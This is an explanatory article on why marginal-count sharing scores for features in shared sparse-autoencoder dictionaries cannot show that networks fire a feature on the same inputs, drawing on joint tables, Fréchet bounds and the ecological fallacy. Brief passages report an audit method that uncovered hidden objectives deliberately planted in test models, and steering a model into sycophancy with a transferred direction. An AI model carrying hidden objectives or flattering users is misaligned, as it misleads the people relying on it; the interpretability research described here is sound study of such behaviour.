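# Why marginal count statistics mislead when measuring feature sharing across networks

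## Features, firings and the table that records them

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network has learned by examining its activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes an input. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites those activations as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. Many of these features are active on a recognisable subject, such as dog faces in photographs or percent signs in text.

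Researchers who compare several networks want to know which features the networks share. Since 2024 they have trained shared dictionaries to find out. A shared dictionary is a single set of features for all the networks, with a separate encoder and decoder for each network. Researchers then score each feature for how widely it is shared. Some scores depend only on how often the feature fires in each network, so a feature can get a perfect score even if it fires on entirely different inputs in two networks. Other scores depend on whether the feature fires on the same inputs, but these have weaknesses too.

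### What a sparse autoencoder does

Take a network that turns each patch of an image, or each token of a text (a word or a piece of one), into a list of 768 numbers, $x$. An SAE processes $x$ in three steps. Its encoder computes one number for every entry in the dictionary, which usually has many times more entries than $x$ has numbers. A TopK step keeps the $k$ largest of these and sets the rest to zero. The decoder has one vector for each entry. It multiplies the vectors of the surviving entries by their numbers and adds them up, and the sum $\hat{x}$ approximates the original activations:

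$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(x - b)), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b$$

The vector $z$ is the sparse code. Training fits the matrices $W_{enc}$ and $W_{dec}$ and the offset $b$ by minimizing the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. Gao et al. (2024) developed this method at OpenAI in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* and used it to train a dictionary of 16 million entries on activations from GPT-4. Earlier SAEs kept their codes sparse with a penalty on large activations, which needed tuning and pulled every activation toward zero. TopK sets the number of active entries directly.

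SAEs limit the number of active entries to make the entries easier to interpret. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, but when an SAE has to represent each input with only a few of its thousands of entries, each entry tends to respond to a narrower range of things. Each numbered entry in the dictionary is a feature, which many papers call a latent or a concept.

### Why separately trained dictionaries do not line up

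The numbering of the entries is arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that shuffling the rows of an SAE's encoder, and the columns of its decoder to match, leaves the function it computes unchanged. Feature 512 in one dictionary therefore has no particular connection with feature 512 in another, so a researcher has to match the entries of two dictionaries before comparing them.

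Matching only partly succeeds, even when both SAEs are trained on the same network. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on one layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed for the starting weights. They paired the entries one to one to maximise average similarity. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder vector and its decoder vector were both matched to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By that standard, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. The figure was 30% for a dictionary of 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B.

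Dictionary size strongly affects this. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports an average match of 93.3% between seeds for an SAE with only 15 features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs of 16,384 features each on GPT-2 and found that the average feature reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs. They counted a feature as reappearing if any entry had a similar decoder vector, which is a looser test, so their figure and the 42% are not directly comparable. They also found that the features which almost never reappeared still lay in a region of activation space that every run recovered, but that the SAEs divided up differently.

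Features are even harder to compare between different networks. Activation vectors from two networks can differ in dimension, and even when they don't, their coordinates have no shared meaning, so a researcher cannot simply take the cosine between two decoder vectors. The only option left is to compare when the features are active. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson et al., 2026) did this for separate SAEs of four language models, pairing each feature with the most correlated feature in the other network. The median correlation was about 0.45. The same procedure gave 0.77 for two SAEs trained on a single network from different seeds.

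Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two features can have identical decoder vectors but never be active together, or perpendicular decoder vectors but identical activity, even when both SAEs reconstruct their activations perfectly. Calling two features "the same" is therefore ambiguous without specifying whether it refers to their decoder vectors or their activity.

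### One dictionary for several networks

A shared dictionary avoids the matching step by giving all the networks one numbered list from the start. The Universal Sparse Autoencoder (USAE), which Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, built for vision models, is a clear example. Each network has its own encoder into the common list and its own decoder out of it. A training step runs as follows:

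1. The procedure picks one of the networks at random and encodes that network's activations for a batch of images into a sparse code.
2. Every network's decoder tries to reconstruct its own network's activations for those images from that one code.
3. The procedure adds up the reconstruction errors and uses the total to update the encoder and decoder of the network it picked.

Suppose the network picked is SigLIP and the batch contains blue patches. SigLIP's encoder lowers its error by representing blue with an entry that the other decoders also turn into their own networks' activations for blue. Over many steps, this pushes the encoders toward using the entries in the same way.

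Thasarathan and colleagues applied the method to the final layers of three networks: DINOv2, which learned from images without labels; SigLIP, which learned to match images with text; and a plain vision transformer (ViT), which learned to classify images. The dictionary has 6,144 features, eight times the largest activation width of 768. They trained it on the training images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and kept the validation images for measurement.

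As a result, each network can activate a numbered feature on its own. To see what feature 40 does in DINOv2, a researcher passes an image through DINOv2 and then through DINOv2's encoder, without using the other two networks. The training loss is designed to produce good reconstructions and has no term that compares one encoder's code with another's. Any agreement between the codes is a by-product, so researchers have to measure how far the networks agree on a given input. Some other shared dictionaries select the active features for all networks jointly, which builds in some agreement. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) splits the dictionary into a shared part and a private part for each network.

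### Firings, counts and the joint table

Thasarathan and colleagues choose a threshold $\tau$ and say that a feature fires for a network on an input when its activation exceeds $\tau$. Each input is one patch of one image. A feature's firing set for a network is the set of inputs on which the feature fires for that network, and the marginal count is the size of that set.

For one feature and two networks, A and B, every input falls into one of four groups: both networks fire the feature, only A does, only B does, or neither does. The joint table records how many inputs fall into each. With invented counts for 1,000 patches it could look like this:

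| | B fires | B does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A fires** | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| **A does not fire** | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| **Total** | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The four inner numbers are the cells. The totals are in the margins, which is where the word "marginal" comes from. The marginal count is 100 for A and 80 for B. The top left cell holds the co-fires, the 60 inputs on which the feature fires in both networks.

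In real dictionaries the "neither" cell is far larger than the rest. In Ognev and colleagues' experiments, each network selects 128 of 32,768 features at every position in the text, so the average feature fires in each network at one position in 256. Over the 300,000 positions they use for single-feature statistics, it fires roughly 1,170 times in each network.

Each additional network doubles the number of cells, because it splits every existing cell into inputs on which the new network fires the feature and inputs on which it does not. $M$ networks therefore give $2^M$ cells. The three vision models need eight cells but have only three marginal counts, and the four language models need sixteen cells but have only four. With three networks, a co-fire means that all three fire, and the inputs on which exactly two fire are spread over three other cells.

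The table also gives a precise meaning to the idea that two networks use a feature without any relation to each other. Two events are statistically independent when the probability that both happen equals the product of their separate probabilities. In the example A fires on a tenth of the inputs and B on 0.08 of them, so independence would put $0.1 \times 0.08 = 0.008$ of the inputs in the top left cell, which is 8 out of 1,000. In counts, with $n_A$ and $n_B$ for the two marginal counts and $N$ for the number of inputs:

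$$\text{expected co-fires} = \frac{n_A \, n_B}{N}$$

The other three cells would then hold 92, 72 and 828. The observed 60 co-fires are far above 8, so A and B are strongly dependent. B fires on 8% of all inputs but on 60% of those where A fires, whereas under independence the two percentages would be equal. Fewer than 8 co-fires would mean that the networks tend to fire the feature on different inputs. For $M$ networks, full independence requires the probability of each of the $2^M$ cells to equal the product of the $M$ separate probabilities of firing or not firing.

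Rare features are expected to fire together at very few positions by chance. If one feature in each of two language models fires at 1,170 of 300,000 positions, and the two features are independent, they would fire together at about five positions.

### Pairing the inputs

A joint table requires paired inputs, because each activation in network A has to be matched with one in network B. Marginal counts don't need this pairing, so a researcher could collect them from different images for each network.

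For vision models, patches are paired by position. Thasarathan and colleagues resampled DINOv2's grid of patches so that each patch covers 16 by 16 pixels, as in ViT and SigLIP. They also dropped the class token, an extra token that represents the whole image, from DINOv2 and ViT because SigLIP has none. The patch in a given row and column then covers the same part of the image in all three models.

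Text is harder because language models split it into tokens differently. One model may read "1989" as a single token where another reads "198" followed by "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, pair the tokens of two models by stepping through both sequences together. If the current tokens spell the same text, they form a pair. Otherwise, the procedure adds tokens to whichever side has the shorter text until the two texts match, then keeps only the activation at the last token on each side. Here, those tokens are "1989" in one model and "9" in the other. The procedure aligned 992 of 1,000 sample texts for Llama and Qwen.

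Ognev and colleagues extended it to any number of models. Their aligner opens a window in each model's token sequence and closes the windows when all the models' tokens decode to the same text, ignoring case and spacing. Each window can hold at most 16 tokens. Among four models, 93% of the windows closed on single tokens, and 11,495 of 11,504 stretches of text aligned from beginning to end. The nine failures came from Khmer, Hebrew and Lao script and from long digit strings in document identifiers. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) instead matches tokens by their character positions in the text.

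So the pairing works well on ordinary English, but it leaves out some tokens. Keeping only the last token assumes that its activation summarises the whole window, which Jiralerspong and Bricken describe as a hope. If a feature fires on "198" but not on "9", the table does not record that firing. With windows this short, the loss is probably small.

### Equally often, or on the same inputs?

"Shared" can mean that the networks use a feature equally often, which can be checked from the table's margins, or that they use it on the same inputs, which can only be checked from the cells. Thasarathan and colleagues measure both. They use firing entropy to measure how evenly a feature's firings divide among the networks, and a separate measure for co-fires. The project page for *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes universality in the second sense, as how often the networks fire together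 on the same input tokens.

The difference matters most when someone wants to carry a result from one network to another. Working out what a feature means is slow, and a dictionary can have tens of thousands of features. Ognev and colleagues therefore write one description per feature and reuse it across their four models. In one check of 90 selected features, the same label fitted all four models for 88 of them. Wu and Che's method, designed for safety audits, interprets a dictionary once, on a panel of known models, and attaches each new model to it by fitting a decoder. A second dictionary covers whatever the first fails to reconstruct, which is where they found hidden objectives they had planted in two test models.

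Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction in Llama's activations that makes the model sycophantic, found the shared features closest to it, and combined Qwen's decoder vectors for those features into a corresponding direction. Adding that direction to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way.

A feature's label describes the inputs that make it fire. If a feature fires on blue patches in one network and equally often on dog faces in another, the label "blue" is wrong for the second network, and comparing the two counts does not reveal the mistake.

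## Sharing scores computed from each network's counts

Several published sharing scores take one number per network, usually the feature's marginal count, and measure how evenly the networks use the feature. Researchers have used these scores to estimate how much of a dictionary several networks share and to pick out features that only one network uses.

### Firing entropy

Thasarathan and colleagues introduced firing entropy (FE) along with their dictionary for DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT. Entropy is a standard measure of how evenly a total divides among categories. Here the categories are the networks, and the total is the number of firings of one feature, added up over all of them. If network $i$ fires the feature $n_i$ times, its share is

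$$p_i = \frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}$$

and the firing entropy across $M$ networks is

$$\mathrm{FE} = -\frac{1}{\log M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \log p_i$$

A network with a share of zero adds nothing to the sum. The sum reaches its maximum, $\log M$, when all the shares are equal, so dividing by $\log M$ puts the score between 0 and 1. The base of the logarithm cancels out.

Here is the calculation for three invented features and three networks, using natural logarithms, so that $\log 3 = 1.099$:

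- Counts of 500, 500 and 500 give each network a share of 1/3. Each term of the sum is 0.366, the total is 1.099, and FE is 1.
- Counts of 500, 500 and 0 give shares of 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The first two terms are 0.347 each, the total is 0.693, and FE is 0.63.
- Counts of 500, 50 and 50 give shares of 0.833, 0.083 and 0.083. The terms are 0.152, 0.207 and 0.207, the total is 0.566, and FE is 0.52.

The last feature fires in all three networks, yet it scores lower than the feature that never fires in the third. FE measures how evenly the networks use a feature, which is not quite the same as how many of them use it. FE also changes slowly near its maximum. If one network fires a feature twice as often as each of the others (1,000, 500 and 500), FE is still 0.95.

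### What the vision dictionary's histogram shows

Thasarathan and colleagues' histogram of FE on ImageNet has two peaks, one at 1 and one at about 0.6. More than 1,000 of the 6,144 features are in the peak at 1, and few fall between 0 and 0.2.

The position of the second peak has a simple explanation. When two of three networks fire a feature equally often and the third never does, the entropy is $\log 2$, and

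$$\mathrm{FE} = \frac{\log 2}{\log 3} = 0.63$$

however often the two networks fire it. This fits Thasarathan and colleagues' own reading, which is that the second group consists of features that favour two models but not all three.

Counts of 680, 100 and 100 also give 0.63, even though one network produces more than three quarters of the firings, so the fit is not proof. A histogram of FE puts both kinds of feature in the same bar, but the three counts behind each score would distinguish them.

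Few features score below 0.2, but the dictionary could still contain a fair number that one network dominates. With three networks, FE drops below 0.2 only if a single network produces at least 94% of the firings. A feature with 90% of its firings in one network and 5% in each of the others scores 0.36. The feature with counts of 500, 50 and 50 scores 0.52, near the second peak, although one network produces five-sixths of its firings. Thasarathan and colleagues take the scarcity of features below 0.2 to suggest that most features are shared and not specific to one model, an inference that needs similar care.

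FE also depends on the images. Thasarathan and colleagues ran the same networks, encoders and dictionary, without retraining, on DTD, a collection of texture photographs. This time the histogram had three peaks, which they attribute to features that fire for one, two and three models. A feature's entropy therefore describes how the networks use it on a particular dataset.

### Searching for features that one network uses

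Thasarathan and colleagues also searched for features with low FE, used the shares to see which network the firings came from, and then inspected the images.

For DINOv2 they found features related to perspective and depth. Two respond to lines that converge towards a vanishing point, and two others to scenes viewed at an angle, one for left views and one for right. Others fire on groups of objects at different depths, on the top face of a box, or on the brim of a dome. The researchers connect these features to DINOv2's training, which compares different views and crops of an image and has the network predict hidden patches.

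SigLIP's low-entropy features often combine a thing with its written form. One fires on star shapes and on the word "star", even when only some of its letters are visible. Another fires on musical instruments and on printed notes. These features are unsurprising, since SigLIP learned from text as well as images.

These selected examples make a plausible case that the search works. But a low count is weaker evidence than it seems that a network lacks a feature. Ognev and colleagues checked this in their dictionary for four language models. They counted a model as a user of a feature if, choosing alone, it selected the feature on at least 0.1% of tokens. On a sample of 20,000 tokens, 1,397 of the 32,768 features had exactly one user. When they extended the sample to 100,000 tokens, only 305 of those still had exactly one. Another 497 had several users, and 593 fell below the threshold in every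 model. Features with four users were much more stable, and 92% kept all four. In the smaller sample the threshold was only 20 firings, so a model with 19 counted as a non-user.

TopK causes a second problem. A feature's activation in a network can be well above zero but not among the $k$ largest, so the count misses it. Ognev and colleagues took 66 of the remaining single-user features, whose activations had shown little or no measurable correlation with those of the other models, and examined the encoders' outputs before the TopK step. For 41 of the 66, other models did respond at the positions where the feature's own model responded most strongly. Only 24 features, 0.07% of the dictionary, were exclusive to one model by this test, and 21 of those were in Gemma. Thasarathan and colleagues also count firings after TopK, so some of the features they assign to DINOv2 could be present in the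 other two networks at lower strength.

### The effective number of models

Ognev and colleagues measure evenness with a different formula, the effective number of models:

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_m n_m\right)^2}{\sum_m n_m^2}$$

The score is 1 when a single network uses the feature and $M$ when all $M$ networks use it equally often. The count $n_m$ is the number of text positions at which network $m$ selects the feature on its own. Each network must select separately because during training the networks often jointly select one list of active features, and counts from that list would be equal by construction.

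The formula looks unrelated to FE, but the two are close relatives. Dividing the top and bottom by $(\sum_m n_m)^2$ turns the counts into shares:

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_m p_m^2}$$

Ecologists know this as the inverse Simpson index and use it to measure the diversity of species in a community. Leinster's book *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) presents it as one member of a family, the Hill numbers:

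$$D_q = \left(\sum_{i} p_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The sum runs over the nonzero shares, and $q$ is the order. Order 2 gives $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$. At order 1 the exponent is undefined, but as $q$ approaches 1 the expression approaches the exponential of the Shannon entropy, which is $M^{\mathrm{FE}}$. Order 0 gives the number of networks that fire the feature. The logarithm of $D_q$ is the Rényi entropy of order $q$. Rényi defined these entropies in 1961, and the ecologist Mark Hill built on them in 1973.

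The table gives the scores for some invented counts.

| Counts | Networks that fire it (order 0) | FE | $3^{\mathrm{FE}}$ (order 1) | $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ (order 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500, 500, 500 | 3 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1,000, 500, 500 | 3 | 0.95 | 2.83 | 2.67 |
| 500, 500, 1 | 3 | 0.64 | 2.01 | 2.00 |
| 500, 500, 0 | 2 | 0.63 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 680, 100, 100 | 3 | 0.63 | 2.00 | 1.61 |
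| 500, 50, 50 | 3 | 0.52 | 1.76 | 1.41 |

Higher orders give less weight to networks with small shares, so $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ distinguishes counts of 500, 500, 0 from counts of 680, 100, 100, while FE does not.

*Entropy and Diversity* warns that a scientist with many indices to choose from might pick the one that best supports the desired conclusion. The book recommends plotting $D_q$ for all orders $q$. In its great ape example, $D_0$ is 8 because there are eight species, but the diversity is close to 1 at nearly every other order because 99.99% of the individuals are human.

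Such a plot would also help with features, but only partly. At every order, the score depends only on each network's share of the firings, not on which inputs the feature fires on or how often it fires in total. Counts of 5, 5 and 5 therefore get the same perfect score as 500, 500 and 500. Ognev and colleagues partly deal with this by leaving out features with fewer than 50 selections in total.

A high $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ can also be weaker evidence of sharing than it seems. When Ognev and colleagues shuffled features among others of similar frequency within each model, their two statistics for balanced use were still 3.65 and 3.43 out of 4, compared with 3.88 and 3.90 for the real dictionary.

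### Alive in every network

The coarsest count score is the order-0 number with a minimum count. A feature is alive in a network if it fires at least a set number of times on the test data, and dead otherwise. A dictionary's score is the percentage of its features that are alive in every network.

In *SPARC*, Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) sort features this way for three encoders: the image and text encoders of CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, and the image encoder DINO. When they trained a universal sparse autoencoder like that of Thasarathan and colleagues on all three, 45.3% of its 8,192 features were alive in all of them, 33.6% in two, 17.7% in one and 3.5% in none. The share of features that were never active was 39.1% for CLIP's text encoder, 31.0% for its image encoder and 9.3% for DINO.

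This score is useful for finding faults in a dictionary but is a very weak test of sharing. A feature with counts of 500, 500 and 1 passes if the minimum is one firing. The score is even less informative under joint selection. SPARC's own method picks one list of active features for all the encoders, and in the full version every feature is alive in all three or dead in all three.

### Activation mass instead of counts

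A count gives a barely active feature the same weight as a strongly active one. Some scores therefore replace the count with activation mass, the sum of the feature's activations over all inputs.

Activations in different networks can have very different scales, so the raw sums are not comparable. In the four language models that Ognev and colleagues use, the typical size of an activation vector differs by three orders of magnitude. They first divide a feature's mass in each network by that network's total mass over all features, which gives $\mu_m$. For a pair of networks, the share of the first is then

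$$r = \frac{\mu_1}{\mu_1 + \mu_2}$$

A value of 0.5 means an even split. With more than two networks, they report the largest distance from 0.5 over all the pairs.

Suppose a feature fires 500 times in each of two networks, with an average activation of 4 in the first and 1 in the second. Its masses are 2,000 and 500, so without the correction the first network's share would be 0.8. If all of the first network's activations are about four times as large, and the networks' total masses are 400,000 and 100,000, then dividing each mass by its network's total gives a $\mu$ of 0.005 for both, and the share is 0.5.

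Researchers also use this kind of score within a single network that processes both images and text, to compare the two kinds of input. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) define a feature's modality score as its average activation on images divided by the sum of its average activations on images and on text. They interpret a score around 1/2 as meaning that the feature serves both. Almost all the features in the four models they studied were active nearly exclusively on one kind of input.

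Images and captions can still have concepts in common when each feature looks specific to one of them. For example, a dictionary could have one feature for dogs in photographs and another for dogs in captions. Papadimitriou and colleagues therefore add a second measure, the Bridge Score, which is high for two features that are active together on matching images and captions and have similar decoder vectors. Unlike the modality score, it needs paired inputs.

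Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, define a shared feature partly by a marginal statistic. Their Iso-Energy Assumption is that a truly shared concept has the same energy, meaning average squared activation, on images as on text. They point out that this condition does not require matching individual images with captions.

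Squaring gives strong activations extra weight, so energies can be equal even when counts are very unequal. Suppose there are equally many images and captions, and a feature fires on 100 images with an activation of 10 and on 10,000 captions with an activation of 1. The squared activations add up to 10,000 for both images and captions, so the energies match. The firing entropy for the same counts is 0.08.

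In practice, Dhimoïla and colleagues rely on more than equal energy. The penalty they add during training compares the codes of matched images and captions, and one of their evaluation measures uses features that are active together on such pairs. They also distinguish "bimodal" features, which are active on both kinds of input, from "cross-modal" features, which carry information that helps match an image with its caption. In ordinary SAEs, they found that some features active on only one kind of input still carried cross-modal information.

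### What the counts are good for

All these scores are easy to compute. For the vision dictionary, they require 18,432 counts, one for each of its 6,144 features in each of three networks. A researcher can run the networks one at a time, keep only the running totals, and add another network later without rerunning the first three.

The inputs have to be comparable, though not paired. If one network processes street scenes and another processes portraits, a difference in counts may come entirely from the photographs. If a feature fires at the same rate in three networks but the first processes twice as many patches as each of the others, the counts could be 1,000, 500 and 500, and FE drops to 0.95. Using firing rates instead of counts fixes this. For text, a tokenizer that splits a year into several tokens also gives a feature for years more positions on which to fire.

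Counts are most informative when one of them is zero. If a network never fires a feature on a large and varied set of inputs, it cannot be firing it on the same inputs as the other networks, so the scores are a sensible first filter. In one version of SPARC without joint selection, the counts show that CLIP's text encoder never fired feature 6463, but not that the two image encoders fired it on different types of images.

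Thasarathan and colleagues describe the 1,000 features at peak entropy as "confirming the USAE learns a strongly universal concept space", but a few lines later they note that uniform firing does not show how often the networks fire a feature on the same tokens. They added the co-fire proportion to measure that.

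## Why equal counts do not show firing on the same inputs

Thasarathan and colleagues' caveat about uniform firing applies to every score computed from each network separately. Equal counts show that a feature fires equally often in each network, but the inputs it fires on could be identical, partly shared or entirely different.

### Shuffling one network's firings

The record of one feature in network B can be written as a column with one row per input, with a 1 where the feature fires and a 0 where it does not. If we randomly shuffle this column and leave network A's column as it is, the number of 1s in B's column, which is B's marginal count, stays the same. Firing entropy, the effective number of models and the list of networks in which the feature is alive also stay the same, because they depend only on the counts. If the column holds activations instead of 1s and 0s, shuffling preserves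 their sum and the sum of their squares, so activation mass and energy do not change either.

The shuffle destroys any correspondence between the two networks. In the earlier joint table for 1,000 patches, the feature fires on 100 patches in A and 80 in B, including 60 where it fires in both. The firing entropy for the counts of 100 and 80 is 0.99. Shuffling B's column reduces the co-fires to 8 on average but leaves the firing entropy unchanged.

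A researcher could also shuffle a whole network by keeping each of its sparse codes intact and assigning the codes to random inputs. This amounts to comparing A's response to one image with B's response to another. Shuffling DINOv2's codes in the vision dictionary this way would leave every feature's firing entropy unchanged, and the histogram would keep its peak of more than 1,000 features at 1. The peak would look the same whether the three networks agreed on every patch or were unrelated.

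This shuffle reorders the inputs without changing any counts, so researchers also use it to test whether an observed overlap exceeds chance. Ognev and colleagues used a different shuffle as a baseline for balanced use. They swapped features of similar frequency within each model, which can slightly change a feature's set of counts.

### Three arrangements of 500 firings

Suppose networks A, B and C process the same 10,000 patches, and each fires a feature on 500 of them. Here are three ways in which that could happen:

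- **Identical sets.** All three networks fire on the same 500 patches, which show dog faces.
- **Independent sets.** A fires on striped patches, B on blurry ones and C on reddish ones, and these properties occur independently of each other.
- **Disjoint sets.** A fires on dog faces, B on keyboards and C on sky, and no patch shows more than one of these.

Under independence each network fires on 5% of the patches whatever the others do, so the expected number of co-fires is $10{,}000 \times 0.05^3 = 1.25$. The same reasoning gives the rest of the joint table:

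| | Identical | Independent (expected) | Disjoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three fire | 500 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Exactly two fire | 0 | 71.25 | 0 |
| Exactly one fires | 0 | 1,353.75 | 1,500 |
| None fires | 9,500 | 8,573.75 | 8,500 |
| **Firing entropy** | **1** | **1** | **1** |

Each of the three networks has a third of the firings in every column, so every column has a firing entropy of 1 and an effective number of models of 3.

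The differences matter to anyone who labels the feature from A's images and applies the label to B. If the sets are identical, "dog faces" fits all 500 of B's firings. If they are independent, "striped patches" fits about 25, because 5% of B's blurry patches are striped. If they are disjoint, the label fits none of B's firings.

Identical sets are also very rare among all the arrangements with the same counts. For three sets of 500 patches drawn at random, the chance of ten or more co-fires would be about one in a million. Trained networks are not random draws, and training a shared dictionary pushes the encoders to use each feature in the same way.

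Disjoint sets should be rare in a well-trained dictionary. But the loss measures the reconstruction from the whole code, and other active features can make up for one that fits poorly. Researchers compute a sharing score to find out whether training has succeeded for a given feature, but firing entropy would be 1 whether or not it has.

Models can also have similar counts even if their features fire on different inputs. When Ognev and colleagues' four models select features separately, each selects 128 at every position, so the average count over the dictionary must be the same for all four. Individual features can still have unequal counts, but those counts vary around the same average.

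### How much overlap the counts allow

The counts do set limits on the number of co-fires. The upper limit is the smallest firing count among the networks, because every co-fire is an input on which the feature fires in all of them.

For the lower limit, consider the inputs on which at least one network does not fire. Network $i$ fails to fire on $N - n_i$ inputs. Adding these up over the networks gives the largest possible number of inputs that are not co-fires, which occurs when no two networks are silent on the same input. At least the remaining inputs must be co-fires:

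$$N - \sum_{i=1}^{M}(N - n_i) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} n_i - (M-1)N$$

This can be negative, in which case the limit is zero. Writing $C$ for the number of co-fires, the two limits together are

$$\max\left(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{M} n_i - (M-1)N\right) \le C \le \min_i n_i$$

Statisticians call these the Fréchet bounds. The counts alone cannot tighten them, because some arrangement of the firings reaches each bound. For the three networks with 500 firings, the expression in the lower bound is $1{,}500 - 20{,}000 = -18{,}500$, which is negative, so the lower bound is 0. The number of co-fires can therefore be anything from 0, when the sets are disjoint, to 500, when they are identical.

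The lower bound on co-firing rises above zero only when the average firing rate across the networks exceeds $(M-1)/M$, which is one half for two networks, two thirds for three and three quarters for four. Suppose the three networks each fired a feature on 9,000 of the 10,000 patches. Each would be silent on 1,000 patches, so at most 3,000 patches could have a silent network, and all three would fire together on at least 7,000. Counts therefore do give information about overlap when a feature is active nearly all the time.

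SAEs are designed to produce features that fire rarely. In Ognev and colleagues' dictionary, the average feature fires at 0.39% of positions in each model. With four models, that rate would have to be 192 times higher before the counts guaranteed even one position where the feature fires in all four. Over 300,000 positions, the average feature fires about 1,170 times per model, so the number of positions where all four models fire it could be anywhere from 0 to 1,170. If the four models' firings never overlapped, they would take up only 1.6% of the positions. Even 256 models could fire the feature that often without any two firing it at the same position.

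The TopK rule does not force overlap either. At a given position, four models that each select 128 features use at most 512 of the 32,768 entries in total, so their selections can easily have no features in common.

### What unequal counts rule out

Counts provide stronger evidence against sharing than for it. The Jaccard index of two firing sets is the number of inputs in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The numerator cannot exceed the smaller count, and the denominator cannot be less than the larger one, so

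$$J \le \frac{n_{\min}}{n_{\max}}$$

If one network fires a feature ten times as often as another, their Jaccard index is at most 0.1, wherever the firings fall. For two networks and 10,000 inputs, some invented counts give these limits:

| Counts | Firing entropy | Lowest possible Jaccard | Highest possible Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500, 500 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 500, 400 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.80 |
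| 500, 250 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 500, 100 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 500, 50 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.10 |

When two networks have a firing entropy as high as 0.92, both fire on at most half of the inputs on which either fires. With three networks and counts of 1,000, 500 and 500, the firing entropy is 0.95, but the first network still has a Jaccard index of at most 0.5 with each of the others. Even the highest firing entropy does not guarantee any overlap between sparse features.

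Unequal counts do not show that the networks use a feature for unrelated things, because one network may fire it on a subset of the inputs where the other does. Suppose a feature fires in network A on 1,000 patches that show dogs, and in network B on only the 100 of those that show Dalmatians. The Jaccard index is 0.1, the highest these counts permit. If the feature fired in B on 100 patches that show keyboards instead, the counts and the firing entropy would be the same.

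Suvorikova and colleagues analyse idealised versions of two situations that produce this kind of containment between separately trained SAEs. In one, feature splitting, one SAE has a single general feature, and another divides the same inputs among several specific ones. They measure the similarity of two features by the cosine between their activations over all inputs. A specific feature that accounts for a share $s$ of the general feature's energy has a similarity of $\sqrt{s}$ with it. If the general feature is split into ten equal parts, each part has a similarity of only 0.32 with it, although together they cover exactly the same inputs.

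Suppose two SAEs each have a feature for animals and another for dogs. In the first SAE, the animal feature fires on all animals, including dogs. In the second, the animal feature is off wherever the dog feature is active, and the dog feature represents both, which is called absorption. If 100 of 1,000 animal patches show dogs, the first animal feature fires on all 1,000 patches and the second fires on only 900 of them. The definition of a shared dictionary allows two encoders to differ in a similar way, with one network using an entry more broadly than another.

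Ognev and colleagues' measurements suggest that features can have related activity across models even when the models use them very unevenly. In their sample of 100,000 tokens, 1,144 features passed the 0.1% threshold in just one model. These features' activations had a median correlation of 0.84 across models, close to the 0.91 for features that passed in all four. Both correlations probably overstate the agreement, because joint selection makes the models keep the same features at each position, a dependence that Ognev and colleagues acknowledge. Still, a researcher who used the threshold alone would have set the 1,144 features aside as specific to one model.

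### The same mistake with census data

Social scientists made this mistake long before sparse autoencoders existed. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) reviewed a practice common in studies of voting, crime and birth rates. Researchers wanted to understand individual behavior but had figures only for areas, so they correlated the area percentages and drew conclusions about individuals.

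Robinson computed both kinds of correlation from the 1930 US census. Across nine regions, the correlation between the percentage of residents who were Black and the percentage who were illiterate was 0.946. Across individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was only 0.203. For birth abroad and illiteracy, the two correlations had opposite signs. About 9.9% of people born abroad were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of those born in the country, which gives a correlation of 0.118 across individuals. But regions with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy, and the correlation across regions was −0.619.

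Robinson explained the gap with the same kind of table that records co-fires. Of the 6,702,000 people aged ten or over in New England, 76,000 were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. These totals are margins, and the regional correlation depends only on totals of this kind. The individual correlation also depends on the cells, such as the 4,000 people in New England who were both Black and illiterate. The margins alone would allow any number from 0 to 76,000 in that cell. Because many different sets of cell counts fit the same margins, Robinson concluded that correlations between areas cannot substitute for correlations between individuals.

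A shared dictionary has one such table for each feature, as the census has one for each region. Suppose a researcher plots each feature's count in network A against its count in network B. Some subjects are common in the images and others are rare, so the points could lie almost on a straight line, with a correlation close to 1. Each feature could still fire on disjoint sets of inputs in the two networks.

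Epidemiologists call the mistake the ecological fallacy. *What can ecological studies tell us about death?* applies Robinson's argument to disease, where the margins are the death rate and the proportion of people exposed to a risk. Neither margin gives the number of exposed people who died.

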